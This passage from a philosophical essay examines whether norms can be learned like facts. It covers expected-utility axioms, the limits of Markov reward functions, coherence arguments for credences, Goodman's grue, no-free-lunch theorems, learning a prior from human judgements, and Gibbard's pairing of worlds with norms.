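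The theorem does not show that anyone ought to have particular preferences. A manager who prefers more neglect to less also has a utility function, as long as his preferences are consistent. The theorem also does not show that people ought to satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity, the "money pump", is separate from the theorem. Suppose someone who owns A would trade it for B, would trade B for C, and would then pay a little to exchange C for A. She ends up with A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the trades. This gives her a reason, by her own standards, not to have cyclical preferences. It gives the neglectful manager no reason to change his preferences, since they contain no cycle.

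### Rewards for single steps

A robot in a corridor acts, sees what happens and acts again. The usual model of this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy assigns an action to each state. The return from a course of events is

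R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the value of a policy is its expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They started from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and one can define the reward for a new step as whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history, which an agent might be unable to remember.

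A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same first step t comes before two histories, the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. They proved that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a utility function of this form represents them, where r is the reward and h is what follows:

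u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

So an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. Contrary-to-duty obligations typically involve such a reversal. Apologising is better than saying nothing after breaking a promise, but worse after keeping one. A Markov reward function can express this only if the state in which the agent speaks records whether it broke its promise.

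### Always left or always right

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. They studied three kinds of task:

1. A set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than every other policy.
2. An ordering of policies, in which Alice may leave some pairs unranked.
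3. An ordering of courses of events of a fixed length, such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty".

For each kind they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function.

A variant of one of their examples shows why. A robot circles a corridor with two junctions, and at each it can pass on the left or on the right. Either way it arrives at the other junction. The residents don't mind which side it uses as long as it always uses the same one, so that they know where to walk. The acceptable policies are therefore "always left" and "always right". Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. One round is then worth:

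- Always left: a + γc
- Always right: b + γd
- Left, then right: a + γd
- Right, then left: b + γc

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, the other two must be optimal as well, since neither can exceed the maximum and together they have the same total. Tossing a coin at every junction would also be optimal. So no reward function can single out the two policies the residents want.

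A simple fix is to include in the state the side the robot used last time and to reward the robot for using the same side again. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group solves such cases by constructing new states. But whoever constructs the states must already know which part of the past the norm is about. A learner who hasn't worked out that consistency matters would have no reason to record the last side used.

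Other tasks fail because they rank one policy above another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Every reward function gives two such policies the same value. Bowling and colleagues exclude these tasks by assumption, because the two policies lead to the same outcomes. The assumption is reasonable for many goals, but people sometimes judge others by what they would have done. A worker who would steal if she found the safe open is less honest than one who wouldn't, even if the safe is always locked.

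Inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. An efficient algorithm based on linear programming finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. However, it needs a full description of the environment, and a task expressible in each of two environments may have no single reward function that works in both.

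### Several values, risk and possibility

Researchers who model human values often give each value its own reward function. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent a person's value system as the weights in a sum of these rewards. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

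A single reward function can reproduce a combination of several rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, requiring the reward function to rank all policies correctly and not just make the right one optimal. They chose this strict standard because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy. Under this standard, a single reward function cannot reproduce the rule "put safety first, and consider comfort only to break ties", except in degenerate cases, and it cannot reproduce the rule of judging a policy by whichever value it serves worst.

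Limits on harm are a common case. Suppose a night robot should make as many useful visits as possible without waking more than one resident a night on average. Plan A makes five visits and wakes one resident. Plan B makes eight but wakes two, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the cupboard all night. Plan A then averages 2.5 visits, while plan B averages four and wakes one resident on average, which is within the limit, so B is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind and conclude that such goals fall outside the rational preferences to which the reward hypothesis applies.

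A limit on the average may be a strange norm if people care about each night separately, but an absolute prohibition also violates an axiom. If no benefit can outweigh even the smallest risk of breaching it, the prohibition violates continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that thresholds are normal in living things, because hunger and temperature have lethal limits. Whether such goals are irrational or the axioms are too narrow is a normative question that no representation theorem will settle.

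Attitudes to risk are also hard to express as rewards for single steps. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000. A utility function can represent this easily, since the second million may add less utility than the first. But whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won, which a Markov reward ignores unless the state includes it. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions rank all conceivable courses of events in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only in scale and zero point. So one can't make an agent cautious by changing its rewards so that its returns follow the curves economists use for risk aversion.

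Their third class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent may comply without ever returning. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward function expresses the task in all of them. Similarly, a rule could forbid a robot from ever leaving a resident where he couldn't call for help, even if he never needs to call.

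These results concern rewards given as a single number that depends on the latest step. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms can learn some tasks in all three classes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several ways of writing goals that can express more than Markov reward, including temporal logic, constraints and strict priorities. Abel and Ho treat the numbers as syntax and the preferences as meaning, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies alike. A learner that infers a reward function from behaviour may therefore find the right ranking even if its numbers differ from the original ones.

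Even a reward function with unlimited memory may be unable to represent the pooled preferences of several people. If one resident ranks news above films above music, another films above music above news, and a third music above news above films, a majority prefers news to films, films to music, and music to news. To match these majorities, a reward function would need all three differences in reward to be positive, but they always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this fact to show that describing the options in more detail can reveal cycles that no reward function fits.

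### Values that resist comparison

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers doubt most when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the resulting "small improvement argument":

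1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either, because if they were, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one.

None of "better", "worse" and "equally good" then applies. Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think one career is better and people just don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks the careers are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her view may explain how the careers can be compared, but it doesn't defend completeness,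 which allows only the usual three answers.

Decision theorists can also give up completeness, as Robert Aumann did in a utility theory he developed in 1962. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other requirements. Each way of filling them yields its own utility function, so one can represent her by a set of functions and count her as preferring one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. A learner then has more to find out, because allowing gaps raises the number of possible rankings of Jones's four worlds from 75 to 355.

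The person still has to choose between a career in law and one in music. If "preference" just means what she is disposed to choose, then whichever career she chooses counts as the one she prefers, but that preference doesn't show which career she judges better. Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a more useful account, on which one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. If law and music are on a par, she may choose either.

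A series of permissible choices can still leave her worse off. She could give up the improved legal job for music, and later give up music for the original legal job. To avoid this, she has to remember what she turned down, much as the robot had to remember which side it used. An observer who sees a single choice can't tell whether she prefers one career, is indifferent between them, or can't compare them. Raising the salary slightly would help separate the last two cases, because it should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent but might not for someone who can't compare the careers.

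### The miners' puzzle

If values are numerical, perhaps we can define what someone ought to do as the action with the highest expected value. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds a logic on this idea, which comes from the linguist Daniel Lassiter, and applies it to the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the miner lowest down dies.

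| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Expected survivors at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. A logic based only on the best worlds gives the wrong answer, because in those worlds the rescuers have blocked a shaft and all ten miners survive. Expected value gives the right answer and also explains why "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" sounds true. If they are in A, blocking it saves ten and blocking neither saves nine. But factual detachment fails here. Even if the miners are in A, the rescuers can't use the conditional to conclude that they ought to block A, because they don't know where the miners are.

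The puzzle is weaker evidence for expected value in particular, because choosing the action with the least bad worst case also means blocking neither. The worst case of blocking neither is nine survivors, while that of the other actions is none. The two rules give different answers once the rescuers are more than 90% sure of A. At 95%, blocking A has an expected 9.5 survivors but a 5% chance that all ten die. What the rescuers ought to do then is much less obvious. Cignarale acknowledges that expectation is only one possible attitude to the values.

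Ties are awkward too. Suppose the rescuers had to block one shaft. Blocking A and blocking B would tie at five, and in Cignarale's logic the rescuers would be obliged to do each, although they can't do both. It seems more natural to say that they may block either. Cignarale regards conflicting obligations as a normal feature of deontic logics and leaves their resolution to later work.

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't allow for doing more than one has to. Suppose a rescuer could raise the expected number of surviving miners by 0.5 by going into the water, at a 30% risk to her own life. Counting every life equally, the expected net gain is 0.2 lives, so by the definition she ought to go. Most people would call that heroic but not obligatory. One could adjust the values to fit that judgment, perhaps by giving her own life extra weight. But values chosen to match the obligations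 can't explain them. Expected value seems to be a good guide to "ought" when the word means the most sensible option, but a poor definition of obligation.

### What alignment research assumes about values

Much research on aligning AI with human values assumes the economic picture. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. The reviewers judged that 90% treated values as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. In 91%, the researchers did not identify the group whose values they meant.

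The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers and selected from the work that cited them between 2016 and 2024. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample probably leans towards research on preferences. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 84% to 89% of the judgements about preferences, measurability and utility, but on 75% of those about whether a paper defined values. That 75% was not far above the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer was.

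Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences must treat values as individual, static and reducible to a single value. The mathematics requires less than that. A utility function can represent a preference for other people's welfare, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent several values separately before adding them up. But a researcher who fits one reward function to people's choices assumes that any two options can be compared and that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. Such a model will misrepresent the values of someone who can't compare two careers, or who thinks that no number of useful visits would justify neglecting a resident.

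## Rules for what to believe

Philosophers call norms for forming and changing beliefs epistemic norms. One such norm is that you ought to believe what the evidence supports. For example, you ought not to judge a resident confused merely because he is slow to answer.

People also follow such norms when they learn ordinary facts. At the snack trolley, the newcomer raised her probability for "residents with frames usually go first" from 0.2 to 0.43 after one observation. Bayes' rule is a theorem, but she could have kept her old probability or picked a new one at random without contradicting any theorem. She was following conditionalisation, the norm that after learning E, your credence in any claim (your degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1) should equal your earlier credence in it given E.

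### Two arguments for coherence

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, logical truths get a credence of 1 and contradictions get 0. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. So a person's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. Probabilism is the norm that everyone's credences ought to be coherent.

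Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If her credences fix the prices she will accept, she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out $1. If both credences were 0.4, she would sell him the same two bets for a total of 80 cents and then owe him $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility of such a loss only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a long debate over what he meant it to show and whether a cogent version of the argument exists.

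One objection is that she could refuse to bet. Another is that losing money seems to be a practical failing, whereas incoherence is supposed to be a fault in her beliefs. Defenders answer that the loss only reveals the fault, which is that she values the two bets at $1.20 when together they are worth exactly a dollar.

A newer argument relies only on accuracy, not money. The Brier score measures inaccuracy, so lower scores are better. To calculate it, take the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), square each gap, and add the squares. If it rains, credences of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

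| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain dominate credences of 0.6 and 0.6, because they are more accurate whatever the weather. Nothing dominates 0.7 and 0.3, because any other pair is less accurate in at least one kind of weather. If each pair is plotted as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the perfect credences for rain and for no rain. Moving an incoherent point to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends, but moving a point along the line brings it closer to one end and further from the other.

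The same holds for larger sets of claims and for many other scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the theorem for any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible situation. No coherent set has an alternative that is at least as accurate in every situation and more accurate in some.

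A measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any others. The argument for probabilism depends on this condition. If we measured inaccuracy by the plain gap instead of its square, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1.0 whatever happened, and so would 0.5 and 0.5, so the case against incoherence would disappear. But someone with credence 0.7 in rain would then expect a better score from a credence of 1, so she could improve her expected score by becoming more certain without new evidence. James Joyce argues that a good measure must be strictly proper, because for any coherent credences some body of evidence makes them the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument. Ben Levinstein adds that how much a belief matters can depend on how things turn out, and that the argument for probabilism fails if the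 score takes this into account.

Both arguments also have a normative premise. The mathematics shows that incoherent credences are less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever turns out to be true. The conclusion that nobody ought to have them depends on the further premise that a person ought not to choose an option when another is sure to be better.

### Where coherence stops

Suppose a colleague of the newcomer's started with a prior of 0.8 that residents with frames usually go first. The observation that moved the newcomer to 0.43 would move the colleague to about 0.92. Both are coherent and have conditionalised correctly, but that doesn't settle whether both are rational. Some philosophers hold that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, which would mean that at least one of the two started with an irrational prior. Others, called permissivists, think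 both may be rational.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has pointed out that outright belief can depend on what a person values, even if the evidence fixes everyone's credences. Suppose two workers both have credence 0.65 that a resident is hard of hearing. For one, a true belief has a value of 1 and a false belief has a value of −2. Believing it has an expected value of 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05, so she should suspend judgement. For the other, a true belief has a value of 2 and a false one has a value of −3. The expected value is then 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25, so he should believe it.

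More data would bring the newcomer and her colleague closer to agreement, because their hypotheses make different predictions about the trolley. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a case in which the data so far don't favor either of two hypotheses. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined in 2030 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

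Past observations are equally likely under both hypotheses, so only the prior favours green. The newcomer has the same problem, because the rule "residents with frames go first until the end of the year, and last after that" fits every snack round she has seen. She could wait until January to test it, but a similar rule can be written with any later date.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen. Whether a definition mentions a date therefore depends on which words one starts with. Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in far more past predictions, which makes it better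 "entrenched". Entrenchment describes how people choose between the hypotheses, but it gives no independent reason to expect green emeralds in 2030.

### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert made a similar point about every possible learning rule in the 1990s, with his no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning. (A different no-free-lunch theorem concerns inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.) *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates Wolpert's theorems with someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 rules for turning past days into guesses. The rule "always guess tasty" makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two in three and three in one. Every other rule, including "guess the opposite of yesterday",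 has the same distribution of errors, although different rules do well in different histories. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time.

The general theorem concerns a finite number of possible cases, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm is any rule that takes labelled examples of some, but not all, of the cases and predicts a label for every case. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a case not among its examples. The theorem states that every learning algorithm has the same expected error, 1/2, averaged uniformly over all the ways labels could depend on cases. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert defends counting only unseen cases by arguing that an algorithm's ability to reproduce its examples is usually of no interest.

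Wolpert concluded that standard methods have no more formal justification than perverse ones. Cross-validation, for example, tests methods on data they were not trained on and chooses the one that does best, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. But the uniform average is a very strong assumption. It makes the label of an unseen case a fair coin toss however many examples the learner has seen, so it describes a world in which nobody can learn anything from examples.

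Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore defend a weaker claim that doesn't need the average. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. So none is best everywhere, though this doesn't make them all equal. Each has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns and not others, which has to come from somewhere other than the data.

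### The circularity argument

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify reasoning from past to future without assuming what is in question. Applied to learners in general, the argument goes as follows:

1. To predict anything it hasn't observed, a learner needs a rule that goes beyond its data.
2. Logic and mathematics can't show that the rule will do well, because there are possible situations in which it does badly.
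3. So support for the rule has to come from experience, such as its record so far.
4. A good record supports using the rule again only if one may infer that what has worked will go on working.
5. That inference also follows a rule. If it is the same rule, the argument is circular. If it is a different one, that rule needs support in turn, and so on without end.
6. So no learner can justify all its rules of learning from data.

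The conclusion is about how rules are justified. Learners do change their rules in response to data, as when a program tries ten methods and keeps the one with the best test score. But the program had the rule for choosing among those methods from the start.

The philosopher Elliott Sober finds a mistake in Hume's version. Hume thought that all such reasoning relies on a single assumption, that nature is uniform, but each inference may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one. The newcomer's inference about the queue assumes that residents don't change their habits overnight, which she could check separately. Checking it separately avoids the circle but leaves the regress, because her check will rest on further assumptions. Samir Okasha thinks a regress of small, testable assumptions is less worrying than one large assumption that nobody could test. That seems right as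 a description of actual inquiry, although it doesn't refute Hume's argument.

In practice, people judge rules by their success. A rule can fail this test even by its own standards. If someone expects past patterns to continue and her forecasts keep failing, she has to conclude that her method will go on failing. But a bad rule can also pass by its own standards. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened will have a poor record, and will infer from it that her rule is about to succeed.

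Goodman thought that induction could not be justified without circularity, and didn't need to be. He argued that the same is true of deduction, since any argument for the rules of logic has to use logic. People accept a rule of inference because it fits the particular inferences they find valid, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. They adjust both until the rules and inferences agree. John Rawls later called this "reflective equilibrium" and used the same method for principles of justice. If Goodman is right, people justify rules of learning in much the same way as moral rules. But two communities could reach different equilibria, and the method gives no way to tell which would predict better.

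### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard algorithms take two inputs, data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user is prepared to consider. A Bayesian algorithm needs a prior to produce anything. Another standard method chooses the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data. If the set of hypotheses is not too rich and there are many independent examples, its choice will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best hypothesis in the set. Nothing similar holds for a method that chooses the hypothesis with the most errors. So some methods are better than others, relative to any model the user supplies.

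This answers Wolpert's comparison of sensible methods with perverse ones, but it doesn't show which model to use. If the newcomer considers only "frames first" and "order of arrival", Bayes' rule will work well for her when one of them is true. If residents in fact go in order of room number, she will become confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits better. Sterkenburg accepts this limit in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), which holds that no model has an absolute justification and that methods can be justified only relative to a model.

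### Learning a prior from people

If the prior can't come from the data, it might come from people's judgements. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes this for neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A network trained on past cases has an implicit prior that depends on technical details, such as which solutions its training procedure finds easily. Christiano calls this prior "somewhat strange" and considers it a safety problem, because the network may generalise to new kinds of cases in ways no sensible person would.

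His alternative uses a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions about the world. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z). Taking Z for granted, they also judge how likely each answer y is for a question x, which gives P(y | x, Z). A network learns to imitate the second kind of judgement, so that people needn't make billions of them. A search then looks for the Z that maximises

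log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all past cases (x, y)

This is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the method amounts to Bayesian learning with a human prior. Suppose one candidate text implies that emeralds are green and another that they are grue. The sums over past emeralds are equal, so the choice depends on Prior(Z), which is lower for the second text because people find grue emeralds very implausible.

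A commenter on the proposal asked whether it only moves the problem to the network that imitates people, since that network has a strange prior too. Christiano answered that this network only has to handle questions drawn at random from the same pool as its training questions, which networks do well. People's judgements cover the risky step from past cases to new kinds of cases. He conceded to another reader that this guarantees good answers only on average, and that a network could still give catastrophic answers too rarely for training to reveal them. He also expects the search for Z to be harder than ordinary training. A follow-up, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

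Even if learning a prior from people worked perfectly, the system would have learned only which prior people have, which is a descriptive fact. To conclude that it ought to use that prior, we must also assume that people's priors are good. Demski expects a prior copied from people to be only mostly right, and would also let people correct how a system reasons.

### Are norms of belief only means to an end?

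Epistemic instrumentalists hold that norms of belief have authority because following them is useful. James Willoughby defends this view, arguing that you should respect your evidence because doing so will help you achieve valuable ends. *Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* calls opponents of instrumentalism "intrinsicalists". They think it is a basic normative fact that we ought to believe the truth, or what our evidence supports.

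The standard objection to instrumentalism is that it gives people too few reasons for belief. Suppose the newcomer glimpses an envelope that gives a resident's middle name as Albert. She has no interest in his middle name and will never need it. Most people would still say that the envelope gives her a reason to believe that it is Albert. Some instrumentalists reply that this reason comes from the aims of a whole community, which relies on its members to be trustworthy sources even about things that don't interest them. Others accept that the envelope is evidence of his middle name but deny that this gives her any reason to form a belief about it.

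Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* separates claims about what the norms require from claims about why they have authority. "Believe what your evidence supports" doesn't mention anyone's goals, but its authority could still come from its usefulness, just as a rule against running in corridors can exist to prevent injuries without mentioning them. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that the norm is the same for everyone, though it is still hard to explain why it would bind someone when following it serves no purpose.

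### Would doubts about morality spread to belief?

Moral error theorists argue that moral judgements are systematically mistaken. When people call gratuitous cruelty wrong, they assume that there is a categorical reason against it, meaning one that applies whatever the cruel person wants and whatever the local customs are. Error theorists think that no such reasons exist. A well-known reply points out that reasons for belief seem to be categorical too. Christopher Cowie sets it out in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), before rejecting it:

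1. If there are no categorical reasons at all, there are no categorical reasons for belief.
2. There are some categorical reasons for belief. If the departure board says that your train leaves at 08:25, you have a reason to believe it, whether or not you want to.
3. So it is false that there are no categorical reasons, and the argument for the error theory fails.

Terence Cuneo adds that anyone who denies premise 2 has to accept that there is no reason to believe anything, including the error theory.

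Cowie answers with a dilemma. If a reason for belief is just evidential support, then the board gives you a reason simply because it raises the probability of an 08:25 departure, and reasons for belief reduce to facts about probability. Moral reasons have no comparable reduction, so an error theorist can accept reasons for belief and still reject moral ones. If a reason for belief is something more than evidential support, an error theorist can accept that the board is good evidence and deny that there is any additional reason. The error theory could be true and well supported by evidence even if nobody had a categorical reason to believe it.

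The second half of the dilemma is convincing. The first is weaker, because evidential support depends on a prior. Seeing green emeralds raises the probability that the next one will be green for people with ordinary priors, but lowers it for people who strongly favour "grue". If "evidence" means evidence relative to a person's own prior, the reduction works, but grue-believers then have as good a reason for their predictions as anyone else. If it means evidence relative to a reasonable prior, the reduction relies on the norm it was meant to remove. Cowie treats the worry that probability may itself need explaining in terms of what is reasonable to believe as a separate issue, but the problem of priors suggests that it is central.

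The parallel between morality and belief is imperfect. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* observes that it makes sense to say someone has a moral reason to be moral, but it is much less clear what a purely epistemic reason to want true beliefs would be. This gives some support to instrumentalists, who look outside epistemology for the reason to want true beliefs.

### Rationality as appropriate behaviour

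In the views considered so far, a single standard of rationality applies to everyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that standards of rationality are social norms like any others. On this theory, a person is something like a language model and continues patterns absorbed from their culture. People act by implicitly answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternatives. A sanction can be as slight as a frown or gossip.

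Epistemic norms fit the same definition. They determine what a community accepts as a valid argument or credible evidence, and a thought is rational if it conforms to them. One such norm, taught in fields like economics and engineering, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An economist who ignores it will have papers rejected. By contrast, Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose bows provide most of the meat in their diet, mostly justified their designs by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. They also didn't know some of the trade-offs in bow design.

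Leibo and colleagues also point out that people often fail to apply a simple rule of logic in abstract laboratory puzzles but use it readily in arguments. This fits their theory, but it also fits the view that people have a general ability to reason which unfamiliar puzzles fail to trigger. They argue mainly that pattern completion explains everything utility maximisation does, with fewer assumptions. The preference for fewer assumptions is an epistemic norm too, so on their theory its authority comes from the scientific communities that enforce it.

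Leibo and colleagues describe their account of rationality as descriptive, and it is more plausible as an account of what people call rational than of what anyone ought to believe. Suppose all the staff in a care home assumed that slow answers meant confusion, and mocked anyone who doubted it. On this account the assumption would count as rational, even if the residents' hearing tests showed that it was false. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that some communities, above all scientific ones, have norms of deferring to feedback from the non-human world, and that successful prediction can strengthen a norm. But sanctions can't change which credences are accurate. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.52 in every culture, though a community may determine whether its members care about the score.

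### What is left of the contrast

Facts can't be learned from data alone. Someone learning about emeralds or snack queues needs a prior or a set of hypotheses, along with a rule for changing her mind, and the data don't supply all of these. So if norms are harder to learn than facts, the reason can't be merely that learning them requires normative assumptions.

Mistakes still come to light in different ways. Two people with different priors about rain can agree in advance to score their forecasts against the same weather. This test requires them to share the norm that failed forecasts count against a forecaster, but few people reject it. Two people who disagree about whether residents with walking frames ought to go first have no comparable test, since they may agree on every prediction about the queue.

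## Uncertainty about what one ought to do

A careful newcomer may stay unsure whether residents with walking frames ought to go first, because there is no agreed test of this. She may also be unsure of the facts, but she has to hand out the snacks despite both kinds of uncertainty.

### Worlds paired with norms

The philosopher Allan Gibbard represents factual and normative opinions together. A complete opinion pairs a possible world, which settles every question of fact, with a complete system of norms. Yalcin (2022) explains in *Modeling with Hyperplans* that Gibbard later recast systems of norms as "hyperplans". A hyperplan permits at least one option on every occasion for choice that anyone could conceivably face. Nobody has an opinion about everything, so Gibbard represents a person's state of mind as the set of pairs she has not ruled out. She thinks she ought to pack her bag if, in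 every remaining pair, the norms permit only packing in the situation that the world describes.

Gibbard's set has no degrees of confidence, but we can add them by giving each pair a probability. Suppose Mr Hall arrives late at the snack trolley. The newcomer has credence 0.6 that standing hurts him. She also has credence 0.7 that people in pain ought to go first, and 0.3 that everyone ought to go in order of arrival. If she treats the two questions as independent, she can multiply:

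| | People in pain ought to go first (0.7) | Everyone ought to go in order of arrival (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing hurts him (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Standing doesn't hurt him (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Mr Hall ought to go first only in the top left cell, so her credence that he ought to go first is 0.42. If she learns that standing does hurt him, she rules out the bottom row and her credence rises to 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7. Her credences in the two norms stay the same because she treated them as independent of the facts. Whether facts can shift the probability of a norm is a separate question.

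Gibbard's pairs work less well when what people ought to do depends on what they know. In the miners' puzzle, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft as long as they don't know where the miners are, so the norms require blocking neither in every pair the rescuers leave open. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in shaft A, they discard the pairs in which the miners are in B, but the norms in the remaining pairs still require blocking neither. Yalcin raises the same problem using the example of a man who ought to pack while he might still catch his train, but no longer ought to once he learns that it is too late. The proposed remedy is to keep worlds and norms in separate sets, and to make what the norms require depend on everything a person knows and doesn't know, rather than on one world at a time.

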